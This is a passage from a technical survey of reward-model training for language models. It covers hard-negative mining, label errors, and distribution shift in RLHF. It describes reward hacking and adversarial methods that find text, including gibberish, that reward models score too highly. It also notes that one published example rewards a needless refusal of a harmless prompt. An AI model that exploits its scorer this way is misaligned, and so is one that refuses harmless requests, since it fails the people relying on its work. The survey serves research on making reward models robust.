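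One of REFORM's published examples is doubtful. A user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The chosen response suggests glitter, and the rejected one suggests cat litter. REFORM's variant of the chosen response is a long refusal with several made-up words. The reward model scored this refusal −3.6 and the cat litter response 0.7, but REFORM labels the refusal as the better answer. Some people would agree, but others would find it a useless reply to a mostly harmless question, and a reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to reward needless refusals. The garbling is a smaller problem, because high-scoring variants of the rejected responses also contain misspellings, so garbled text can be on either side of a pair.

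Pathmanathan and Huang also allow a version in which the reward model steers an ordinary policy towards good answers, which saves the compute of training a separate policy. The reward model's errors can then affect both the search and the labels. If it scores confident falsehoods highly, it will steer the policy towards them and label them as good answers.

In *rewordbench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues avoid this labelling problem by training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. A paraphrase needs no label as long as it keeps the original meaning. This training roughly halved the drop in performance caused by rewriting the Chat Hard pairs in RewardBench. The method helps when a reward model reacts to wording, but it can't correct a wrong judgement of the content, because the model would misjudge the paraphrase in the same way.

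### Training a policy to make two reward models disagree

REFORM steers a fixed policy one token at a time. In Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues train a new policy to find errors, much like the adversary that chooses negatives in the minimax account of mining. $R_1$ is the reward model under attack and $R_2$ is a second reward model, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The adversarial policy receives this reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$:

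$$R_{adv}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)&\text{if }R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\R_1(x,y)-C&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. The constant $C$ is a large penalty, so the policy first has to write something that $R_1$ scores above average.

The weight $\lambda$ is greater than 1 because disagreement alone doesn't show that an answer is bad. Suppose one answer scores 3 with $R_1$ and 1 with $R_2$, and another scores 1 and −1. The gap is 2 in both cases, but both reward models rate the first answer above average. With $\lambda=10$, the adversarial policy's reward is −7 for the first answer and 11 for the second. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12. At these settings, the policy gains far more by lowering the $R_2$ score than by raising the $R_1$ score further above the threshold.

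They filter the responses that the policy writes during training. A response must score above $T(x)$, and its value of $R_1-\lambda R_2$ must be more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. If those values are normally distributed, 2.5% of ordinary responses pass the second test. Each response that passes both tests becomes the rejected response in a new pair. The chosen response is an ordinary answer from the starting policy that $R_1$ scores above average but below the rejected response. If the label is right, $R_1$ therefore ranks every new pair wrongly.

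Bukharin and colleagues tested the attacks on three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the target model scored the adversarial response higher but a judge preferred the other response in the pair. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method, and a language model, Llama 405B, judged a larger set. There were two baselines. One replaces words with synonyms, and the other trains a policy against the target model for three times the optimal duration so that it over-optimises the score.

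| Reward model attacked | Synonyms, judged by people | Over-optimisation, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 20% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 24% | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 18% | 79% | 82% |

In the middle row, people preferred the ordinary answer in 83% of pairs, but Llama 405B preferred it in only 24%. This gap is a reason to be cautious about using a language model to confirm the labels. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may fool language-model judges as well as reward models.

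They also ran a synthetic experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. This model labelled the training data for two smaller reward models, which were trained on the data in different orders. An attack now succeeded only if the target model scored it above average and the large model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 unseen prompts, over-optimisation on 1.3% of them, and synonym replacement on none. On the training prompts, Adv-RM succeeded 93% of the time. This fell to 73% without the filter, 16% with equal weights for the two reward models, and zero without the threshold $T(x)$.

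### What the extra pairs achieved

The rejected responses had crude faults that differed between reward models. The Skywork model, for example, gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. Attacks on that model sometimes worked on others, but attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the trained policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the adversarial responses. A third round brought almost no gain.

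Training a policy against the new reward model is a better test than repeating the attack, because the policy is optimized only for a high score. With a conventional reward model, real quality rises for a while and then falls as the policy exploits the reward model's errors, which is known as reward hacking. Policies trained against the Adv-RM reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps. Their best performance was only slightly better, so the main gain was that developers could train for longer before the policy deteriorated. The improvement barely shows on ordinary benchmarks, with accuracy on RewardBench rising from 83.3% to 84.0%.

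Two rounds of Adv-RM took 672 hours on A100 chips, compared with 224 for conventional training. RRM, which uses less compute than Adv-RM, was a strong competitor. It adds pairs that contain responses to other prompts and needs no adversarial policy, but its training runs were less stable than those with Adv-RM.

Later work supports the main finding. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained against adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to their starting point than policies trained against the original reward models, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* applies adversarial training to models that check each step of a solution. It trains the checker against an opponent model because a fixed set of mistakes tends to leave out newer and subtler ones.

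### When disagreement is the wrong label

Adv-RM treats strong disagreement as evidence of a bad answer. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in the synthetic experiment, where they could compare disagreement with the large model's score. The correlation was −0.05 among ordinary responses, so disagreement barely predicted quality there, but −0.70 among adversarial responses. This difference is why the filter is strict. It also suggests that subtracting a penalty for disagreement during policy training, a popular remedy for reward hacking, mostly adds noise while the policy still writes ordinary answers.

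The correlation of −0.70 might not hold for another search or for a second reward model with different weaknesses. The adversarial responses had target scores similar to those of ordinary ones, so the amount of disagreement depended mainly on how low $R_2$ scored them. The correlation therefore shows mostly that $R_2$ tracked quality on the strange responses this search produced.

The negative label is wrong when $R_1$ is right and $R_2$ is wrong. REFORM shows that reward models give some good answers very low scores. Suppose $R_2$ scores text in capital letters too low, and the adversarial policy writes a sensible warning in capitals, which scores 0.5 with $R_1$ and −2 with $R_2$. With $\lambda=10$ and a threshold of 0, this earns a reward of 20.5. The warning passes the filter and becomes a mislabelled negative, so the new reward model learns $R_2$'s error. The large $\lambda$ adds to this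 risk because it rewards the policy for any text that $R_2$ scores low, even if the text is good.

The human judgements give a rough estimate of how often labels are wrong. Annotators did not prefer the ordinary answer in 17% of the pairs for one Nemotron model, 21% for the other, and none for the Skywork model. Some of these pairs were ties, so the share of reversed labels is probably smaller.

Adv-RM never turns errors that both reward models share into training pairs. For example, if both models give the friendly but wrong answer to the train question a score of 2.4, the adversarial policy earns 2.4 − 24 = −21.6 for writing it, so the search trains the policy to avoid that answer. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss bad answers that all the reward models rate highly.

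Reward models with a common origin are likely to share errors. The two models in the synthetic experiment had the same architecture and training data, and differed only in the order of the data. If annotators had favoured long or flattering answers, both models would have learned to do so. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites evidence that reward models rank text from their own base model's family slightly higher. Two reward models built on the same base would then tend to overrate the same text, so a second model from another family is a better choice. Models from different families can still share weaknesses that come from the task. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* used a language model to propose and refine possible biases, and found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, often favours responses with invented content. Two reward models that can't check facts may both make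 this mistake and therefore agree.

Adv-RM therefore works best on faults that one reward model misses and the other catches, such as missing punctuation. A persuasive false statement is harder to find this way and probably more harmful to a user. A verifier or a person with the relevant knowledge can supply the evidence the reward models lack, but then the method loses its main advantage, which is that it needs no new labels.

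### Gibberish with high scores

REFORM considers only its policy's five most probable tokens, and Adv-RM starts from a model trained to write normal answers, so both searches stay fairly close to readable language. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched beyond readable language and found text with no discernible meaning that leading reward models score above answers by GPT-5. One of these reward models had ranked first on RewardBench 2. Strings of random tokens got low scores, so the high scores come from particular patterns, which Zhang and colleagues found by optimising against the reward model.

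A fluent policy rarely writes gibberish, and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy discourages it further. The danger is greater when developers train for a long time with a weak penalty, or use the reward model to rank text from outside sources. A reward model's success against REFORM or Adv-RM gives little reason to expect that it would reject this gibberish. Gibberish is easy to label because it is a bad answer to almost any prompt, and Zhang and colleagues propose using it in adversarial training.

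## Choosing negatives: wrong labels and excessive difficulty

Most hard negatives are fluent answers, so unlike gibberish, they have to be judged by a person, a program or another model. Choosing negatives by score concentrates the judge's mistakes in the training data. Correctly labelled pairs may also be too difficult for a model to learn from, though the evidence is divided.

### How mining collects label errors

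Suppose a verifier rejects 2% of correct answers and catches 90% of wrong ones. A policy with a 95% pass rate writes 950 correct and 50 wrong answers in every 1,000. The verifier rejects 19 of the correct answers and 45 of the wrong ones, so about 30% of the answers collected as negatives are correct.

| Pass rate | Correct answers rejected, per 1,000 | Wrong answers rejected, per 1,000 | Correct answers among the negatives | Wrong answers among the positives |
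|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 450 | 2% | 9% |
| 80% | 16 | 180 | 8% | 2% |
| 95% | 19 | 45 | 30% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 20 | 9 | 69% | 0.1% |

The verifier's error rates are the same in every row. The share of negatives that are actually correct answers rises because a better policy produces fewer wrong answers, while the number of correct answers rejected by mistake hardly changes.

Selecting by score raises the mislabelled share further, as REFORM's filter can. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of mislabelled to truly wrong answers is multiplied by

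$$\frac{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose developers keep only negatives that score above the chosen response. Two correct answers score about equally well, so this filter keeps half of the mislabelled negatives but perhaps a tenth of the wrong answers. At a 95% pass rate, it keeps 9.5 mislabelled negatives for every 4.5 real ones, so 68% of the kept negatives are mislabelled. With a better reward model that keeps only 2% of the wrong answers, the share rises to 91%. The Bradley–Terry loss then gives these mostly mislabelled pairs the largest weights.

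The damage depends on whether the verifier's mistakes have a pattern. If they are random, and a flexible scorer trains on independently drawn positives and negatives, the ratio formula puts the ideal score gap between correct and wrong answers at

$$\log\left(\frac{0.98}{0.02}\times\frac{0.90}{0.10}\right)=\log 441\approx 6.1$$

The pass rate cancels out, so a model trained on enough data would still learn the right order even with 69% of the negatives mislabelled. Selecting by score narrows the gap to 4.5 in the first case above and 2.9 in the second.

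Real verifiers tend to repeat their mistakes. In the train example, a program that looks for "16:15" rejects "Quarter past four" every time. That wording then occurs only among the negatives, and the reward model learns to penalise it however much data there is.

### A correction that needs the error rate

Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, corrected for mislabelled negatives without identifying them. They trained image encoders with random images as negatives, some of which belong to the same class as the image under comparison. If that class makes up a share $\tau$ of all images, the average of $e^{s}$ over random images is a mixture:

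$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}[e^{s}]=\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{same class}}[e^{s}]+(1-\tau)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{other classes}}[e^{s}]$$

The loss ought to use only the last average. Solving for it, and estimating the others from $N$ random images with scores $s_i$ and one known positive with score $s^+$, gives

$$g=\max\left\{\frac{1}{1-\tau}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{s_i}-\tau e^{s^+}\right),\ g_{\min}\right\},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+N g}$$

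The floor $g_{\min}$ is the lowest value the true average could have. Without it, a small sample could make the estimate negative.

In the earlier example, the positive scores 2 and the negatives score 1.5, −1 and −3. Correcting with $\tau=0.1$ reduces the negatives' contribution to the denominator from 4.90 to 2.98, and the loss from 0.51 to 0.34. The correction strengthens the pull towards the known positive, which on average offsets the pushes away from other members of its class, but it doesn't identify which image was mislabelled.

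On the image dataset STL10, the correction raised accuracy by 4.26 points using the same training batches. On a dataset with 100 image classes, where $\tau$ is only about 0.01, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 74.6%. The method assumes that $\tau$ is known and that every class is equally common. Developers estimate $\tau$ from labelled data or try several values.

Robinson and colleagues, whose full method combines this correction with hard sampling, trained four encoders on STL10, with random or hard sampling and with or without the correction. Hard sampling with the correction did best, and either change alone gave about the same smaller gain over random sampling without the correction. On another image dataset, tinyImageNet, accuracy was 53.4% with neither, 53.7% with the correction alone and 57.0% with both. In experiments on sentences, adding the correction to hard sampling made training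 numerically unstable, so they left the correction out.

For a reward model, $\tau$ would be the share of good answers among the rejected ones. It ranges from 2% to 69% in the verifier example, so a single value would correct too little on easy prompts and too much on difficult ones. A developer could estimate $\tau$ for each prompt from the pass rate and the verifier's error rates. However, sixteen samples give only a rough pass rate, and someone has to measure the error rates by hand. The correction also assumes that mislabelled negatives resemble the known positives, which isn't true if the verifier rejects one particular wording.

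### Relabelling in text search

The best measurements of mislabelled negatives come from text search. Annotators usually read only a few passages per query, which leaves many relevant passages unlabelled, and mining selects them as hard negatives.

Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used language models to find mislabelled negatives. GPT-4o-mini compared each query's mined negatives with the known positive, and the more expensive GPT-4o then checked the queries with flagged negatives. By the paper's counts, 326,301 of the 485,823 queries in MS MARCO, a large set of search queries, had at least one mislabelled negative. That is 67%, although the paper's text gives 56%.

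They then trained retrievers on different versions of the data and tested them on BEIR, a collection of search tasks. They scored the retrievers with nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages rank nearer the top of the first ten results. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a point here means 0.01.

| Treatment of the flagged passages | E5, 110 million parameters | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as negatives | 0.508 | 0.504 |
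| Delete the query and all its passages | 0.506 | – |
| Delete only the flagged passages | 0.511 | 0.502 |
| Relabel them as positives | 0.515 | 0.518 |

Relabelling raised E5's score by 0.7 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 1.4. Deleting the same passages raised one model's score by 0.3 and lowered the other's by 0.2, so most of the benefit seems to come from the additional positives. E5 improved more on the seven tasks whose datasets were absent from training, where relabelling raised its score from 0.425 to 0.445.

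In a separate experiment, Thakur and colleagues dropped 8 of 15 training datasets, leaving 42.5% of the original pairs. E5's score on 14 BEIR tasks rose from 0.519 to 0.529. This is weaker evidence about label errors, because the dropped datasets may have been unhelpful for other reasons. Some of the gain may also be specific to BEIR, since the researchers chose which datasets to drop partly by their effect on BEIR scores.

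The relabelling contains errors. On 670 pairs, Cohen's kappa with human judgments was 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini. For a query about whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine, the model accepted a passage about *Food & Wine*. In another case, the original label was wrong. For a query about when the top professional ice hockey league began, the "positive" passage gives 1997, the year one team joined it, while the supposed negative gives the correct year, 1917.

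*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses an open model, Qwen3-32B, and adds a middle category between positive and negative. The model copies out any part of each passage that answers the query, then ranks these extracts. *ARHN* relabels a negative as a positive if its extract ranks above the positive's, and drops it as ambiguous if its extract ranks lower. A negative with no answer remains a negative. E5 trained on this data scored 0.521 on BEIR.

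Choi and colleagues attribute the gain to combining relabelling and dropping, and report scores of 0.511 for relabelling alone and 0.510 for dropping alone. The relabelling score is doubtful because all 16 task scores behind it match, to three decimals, those that Thakur and colleagues published for deleting the passages flagged by GPT-4o-mini. Someone probably copied the wrong column. The scores for untreated data also match Thakur's exactly, which suggests that Choi and colleagues reused them instead of retraining the baseline. Their results for a second retriever, based on Mistral-7B, don't have this problem. It scored 0.546 with untreated data, 0.547 with dropping, 0.551 with relabelling and 0.554 with both.

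Relabelling with a weak model can be worse than leaving the data alone. When Choi and colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B with the 8-billion-parameter version, E5's score fell to 0.501. The smaller model relabelled or dropped an average of 7.0 of each query's ten negatives, compared with 3.8 for the larger one. Its agreement with human judgements was only slightly lower (a kappa of 0.31, against 0.37), so moderate agreement with people does not guarantee that relabelling will help.

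### Relabelling for reward models

In experiments by Thakur and colleagues, relabelling raised a reranker's BEIR score from 0.575 to 0.583. A reranker takes a query and a passage together and returns a score, so it is the closest equivalent to a reward model in these experiments. Reward models are therefore likely to benefit from relabelling too.

Rechecking only the rejected answers leaves far fewer to review. At a 99% pass rate, the verifier in the earlier example rejects 288 of every 10,000 answers, of which 198 are correct. Suppose a stronger judge rereads those 288 and marks as correct 90% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Removing the answers it marks as correct reduces the mislabelled share of the negatives from 69% to 19%. The judge needs to make different mistakes from the verifier.

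Relabelling also has an advantage over deletion when the verifier's errors have a pattern. When developers relabel "Quarter past four" as correct and pair it with a wrong answer, they give the reward model direct evidence that a correct time in words is acceptable. Deleting it would leave that wording out of the training pairs.

Open-ended answers are less suited to this approach. Two pieces of advice about insomnia may be equally good, and labeling one correct and the other incorrect adds an arbitrary preference. Choi and colleagues avoided this by dropping ambiguous answers. Training on the pair as a tie also avoids it.

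### When the label is right but the pair is difficult

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that some preference pairs are too difficult for a given model and that training on them makes it worse. To measure difficulty, they split a dataset in half at random, trained a policy with DPO on each half, and recorded each pair's loss under the policy that hadn't seen it. They averaged this loss over three random splits. Models took longest to learn the pairs with a high loss, and the order of learning was similar across models and training runs.

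They then trained policies on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-scored answers. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model won 28.9% of comparisons, up from 12.5% with all the data. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 15.5% to 25.3%. Part of this gain reflects longer answers, since the Llama model's improvement shrank from 9.8 to 6.7 points after adjusting for length. Ordering the easy pairs by difficulty instead of shuffling them made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the difficult ones.

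Mislabelled pairs would also have a high loss. To test whether wrong labels explained the drop in performance, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs in another dataset, and performance still dropped when training reached them. This rules out that nearly all of those labels were wrong, but not that many were. If 30% had been wrong, reversing every label would have left 70% wrong. On UltraFeedback, they reversed only the labels that a separate reward model disputed, and the Mistral model's win rate rose only from 12.5% to 13.1%. That supports their view, but the reward model could have missed errors, and reversing a label doesn't help if the two answers are equally good. The difficult pairs also did more damage in UltraFeedback, which is known to contain label errors, than in a smaller, cleaner dataset.

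Their evidence about model size is more direct. On the cleaner dataset, a 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of the pairs and a 14-billion-parameter model with the easiest 81%. If label errors were the only problem, the best share should be about the same for both models, although a larger model might tolerate errors better.

Six months later, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached nearly the opposite recommendation. They took an existing language model that had already been trained with DPO and ranked preference pairs by its DPO scores, which they call implicit rewards. The gap $\Delta r$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps and trained a different model on them. These are the accuracies of 2-billion-parameter reward models on RewardBench:

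| Preference data | Overall: smallest gaps, 10% | Overall: random 10% | Overall: all pairs | Reasoning: smallest gaps, 10% | Reasoning: random 10% | Reasoning: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 56.2% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 61.4% | 63.4% | 83.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 69.0% | 68.9% | 70.6% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 75.6% | 77.2% |

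Overall, the selected tenth beat a random tenth on all four datasets, but training on the full dataset was still better on three. On reasoning, the selected tenth did worse than a random tenth on three datasets and scored 22 points below the full Skywork data. Selecting pairs with a small gap under another model apparently doesn't find the ones that teach a reward model to notice calculation errors.

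The ranking also puts the wrong pairs first for its stated purpose. Qi and colleagues prefer small gaps because the model is most uncertain at a gap of zero, and they assume that gaps in good data are never negative. But they rank by the signed value, so a pair with a gap of −3, where the model strongly prefers the rejected response, comes before a pair with a gap of 0. Such pairs include mislabelled ones. On SHP, training on the lowest 5% gave 62.8% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10%. Having fewer pairs is unlikely to fully explain the lower accuracy, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs and the Skywork subset had fewer than 8,000. They did not compare the lowest 5% with a random 5%.

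The two definitions of difficulty are equivalent if one model supplies both the gap and the loss, because the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta r)$, which rises as the gap shrinks. But the two papers used different kinds of model. Gao and colleagues used versions of the policy they wanted to train, fitted to half of the same dataset, so a high loss means that the pair conflicts with what that policy learned from similar pairs. Qi and colleagues used a separate, already aligned model, and a pair that is difficult for that model may be manageable for the model in training.

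Both papers include experiments on UltraFeedback. Qi and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies with DPO, as well as reward models. The policies won 19.5% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons when trained on the tenth of pairs with the smallest gap, 17.5% when trained on a random tenth, and 16.8% when trained on all pairs. This conflicts with the claim that the most difficult pairs are harmful if the two papers' difficulty rankings agree, but neither paper compares them. Qi and colleagues credit one baseline to Gao and colleagues, but describe it as selecting pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which is different from Gao and colleagues' method. It is therefore unresolved whether the most difficult pairs harm policies. For reward models, the direct evidence supports using small-gap pairs when there is only enough compute to train on a tenth of the data, but it doesn't support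 discarding the rest when there is enough compute for all of it.

### Rules for selecting negatives

Most practical rules select negatives that are hard but not the hardest. Here are four such rules applied to five rejected answers to the train question. All the scores are made up, and the chosen answer scores 2.0. A string-matching verifier has wrongly rejected "Quarter past four."

| Rejected answer | Score | Semi-hard, margin of 3 | Highest score below 95% of the chosen score | Drop the highest-loss fifth, keep above-average losses | Middle score |
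|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly answer giving "about 16:00" | 2.4 | – | – | – | – |
| "Quarter past four." (correct) | 1.8 | Kept | Kept | Kept | – |
| "Some time after four, probably. Check with the station." | 0.3 | Kept | – | – | Kept |
| Near miss giving 16:05 | −0.5 | Kept | – | – | – |
| "Trains run on steel rails." | −4.0 | – | – | – | – |

Every rule discards the friendly wrong answer, which is the most useful negative for training the reward model, and three of them keep the correct answer as a negative. If the top two scores were swapped, those three rules would discard the correct answer and keep the friendly one. These rules help only if mislabelled negatives usually score higher than convincing mistakes, and the scores alone can't show whether they do.

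**Semi-hard negatives.** A semi-hard negative scores below the positive, but by less than a set margin. The term comes from a 2015 paper on face recognition by Florian Schroff and colleagues, who, according to Robinson and colleagues, found that some negatives are too hard. The 95% rule from document search is similar. In the comparison by Choi and colleagues, it gave E5 a BEIR score of 0.511, against 0.508 for untreated data. The rule doesn't transfer directly to Bradley–Terry reward models, because their scores have no fixed zero. Adding 100 to every score in the table would move the cutoff from 1.9 to 96.9, and only the remark about steel rails, now at 96, would fall below it. A fixed margin between the two scores avoids this problem.

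**Dropping the highest-loss fifth.** In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) used loss to select training examples for harm classifiers. They calculated the loss on every example with a 300-million-parameter classifier, removed the 20% with the highest loss as likely errors, and kept the remaining examples whose loss was above the dataset average. They chose 20% as a rule of thumb and didn't test other values. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the cut removes at least three good examples for every bad one. If 30% are wrong, at least an eighth of the examples left after the cut are still mislabelled.

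They fine-tuned a larger model on the selected examples, had it write 10,000 new prompts and trained the classifier on those. On ToxicChat, a test set of real user prompts, the F1 score fell from 0.69 to 0.57. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that are flagged) at a single threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, rose from 0.74 to 0.78, so the classifier probably got better at ranking prompts but its threshold was badly placed. F1 rose on the three other test sets. The experiment tested the whole procedure, so the effect of the 20% cut alone is unknown.

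Ilin and colleagues next rewarded the generator for prompts on which the classifier had a high loss, without checking the labels. The generator soon began to write harmless prompts when asked for harmful ones, and vice versa, because a wrong label reliably produces a high loss. After a second round, F1 on ToxicChat was 0.47 and the area under the curve had fallen to 0.69.

**Verifier-guided selection and weighting.** An outside check can distinguish hard negatives from wrongly labelled ones better than the scorer's own output can. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, built a verifier that compares a maths solution with a reference and grades six kinds of fault, including contradictions, missing steps and a wrong final answer. It combines the grades in a weighted sum to give a "wrongness" score between 0 and 1. They started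 with about 600,000 solutions, removed the trivial successes and hopeless failures, and kept about 10,000 pairs in which the rejected solution had a wrongness score between 0.3 and 0.7 and a clear fault in structure or logic. This is a version of choosing the middle score, using a verifier instead of the reward model.

In one example, John buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly calculates the discounted price as $10.80, but then subtracts the undiscounted $12 from $20 and gives $8 as the change. Its wrongness is 0.37, of which the wrong final answer contributes 0.25. A solution with a wrong final answer and almost no other fault would fall below 0.3, so the rule can exclude the negatives that are closest to being correct.

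Lu and colleagues also weight each pair in the DPO loss. The raw weight is

$$w_{raw}=\text{wrongness}+(1-c)+\frac{p}{100}$$

where $c$ is the policy's confidence in the final answer and $p$ is the perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the policy. They divide by the batch average to get $w_{norm}$, and use

$$w=\text{clip}\left(1+0.3\,(w_{norm}-1),\ 0.5,\ 2\right)$$

A pair with twice the average raw weight therefore counts only 1.3 times as much as an average one. No weight can fall below 0.7, so the lower limit never applies, and the upper limit applies only when the raw weight is more than four times the average. The formula also gives more weight to solutions with low confidence, which works against the selection rule, since that rule is meant to find confident mistakes.

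Lu and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter policies and compared the method with DPO on random pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. The method's accuracy was 1.6 to 3.0 points higher on GSM8K and MATH. For the policy they had fine-tuned themselves, random pairs lowered MATH accuracy from 65.2% to 64.1%, while the selected pairs raised it to 67.1%. The experiment changed selection and weighting together, so it can't separate their effects, but the weights were mild and probably explain little of the difference. They didn't train a reward model on these pairs.

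## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Training pairs that work for a reward model at the start of reinforcement learning may not work later. Developers usually collect them from the starting policy, but each update makes the policy write more of whatever the reward model scores highly. Suppose the starting policy adds "Do allow for delays" to one answer in fifty, and the reward model slightly overrates those answers. The error barely affects the reward model's training loss. After reinforcement learning, the policy may put three such warnings in every answer, and the reward model was never trained on answers like that.

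Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more comparisons from the starting policy don't necessarily fix it. Even with unlimited comparisons, the reward model converges to the parameters that best fit the starting policy's responses. Unless the model can represent people's preferences exactly, different parameters will generally fit the later policy's responses better.

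### Why errors at the top matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out which of a reward model's errors do the most damage. They start from the formula given earlier for a fully trained policy, in which each response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{SFT}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. They measure true quality on a scale where the starting policy's responses spread evenly from 0 to 1, and assume that the reward model's scores spread the same way. If $g(u)$ is the true quality of responses with score $u$, the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy is

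$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

The exponential gives high-scoring responses most of the weight. At $\beta=0.1$, the top-scoring tenth of the starting policy's responses make up 63% of the trained policy's output, and the lower-scoring half make up less than 1%.

Zhang and colleagues used the formula to simulate reward models that put part of the ranking in reverse order. It gives these win rates, where 50% means no improvement:

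| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Correct ranking | Top half reversed | All but the top tenth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 60% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 63% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 60% | 64% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 55% | 84% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 52% | 97% |

A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point. If the reward model reverses the ranking of the top half, the win rate first rises and then falls back towards 50% as $\beta$ decreases, as is usual in reward hacking. A reward model that ranks only the top tenth correctly does harm under light training but is almost as good as a perfect one under heavy training.

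The weight in the formula depends on a response's score, not its true quality, so a bad response with a top score does at least as much damage as ranking excellent responses in the wrong order. At $\beta=0.02$, the top-scoring 1% of responses make up 39% of the trained policy's output, so a few hard negatives in that group could ruin the output. The model is simplified because it assumes equally good responses always get equal scores, whatever their style.

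The same paper's experiments used a different kind of scorer, a language model that grades each answer against a checklist. It agreed with a GPT-4.1 judge on 66.2% of answer pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of those from a stronger one, counting ties as errors. GPT-4.1 then revised the checklists to separate two answers to the same prompt. Agreement on the stronger model's pairs rose to 42.2% when the two answers were good, 45.8% when they were very good, and 49.2% when the revision used four pairs of very good answers.

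### Reweighting old comparisons

The most direct remedy is to collect new human comparisons of the current policy's responses, but this is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. If $\pi^1$ is the starting policy and $\pi^i$ is the current one, each pair's Bradley–Terry loss gets the weight

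$$w=\frac{\pi^i(y_w|x)\,\pi^i(y_\ell|x)}{\pi^1(y_w|x)\,\pi^1(y_\ell|x)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write the chosen response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair's loss is multiplied by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh pairs from the current policy, so the method needs no new labels. But the guaranteed bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. The reward model also can't learn about kinds of responses missing from the old data this way.

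The researchers alternate between training the policy on 100,000 samples and retraining the reward model with the new weights. They also change the penalty to measure movement from the latest policy instead of the original one, because the retrained reward model should be most accurate near the latest policy.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges. On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard reinforcement learning and 73.6% with two rounds of retraining. For a 1.5-billion-parameter policy from another family, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, 3 to 4 points.

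The weighting may explain little of this. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words in a response produces extreme ratios, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them by raising each to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. Powers of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, which correct more strongly, did no better. In a separate run, standard training gave a win rate of 59.6%, and changing only the reference point of the penalty raised it to 67.5%. One retraining of the reward model brought it to 68.6% and two to 71.7%. The comparison doesn't include a reward model retrained without weights, so it can't show whether a fresh reward model helps simply because the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit its particular errors.

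A toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where the researchers used the full weights, supports the idea more clearly. Standard training soon stalled because the reward model, a tiny network, fitted only the region around the starting policy. With reweighting, the policy came close to the best possible result in three rounds.

### Letting the reward model label new responses

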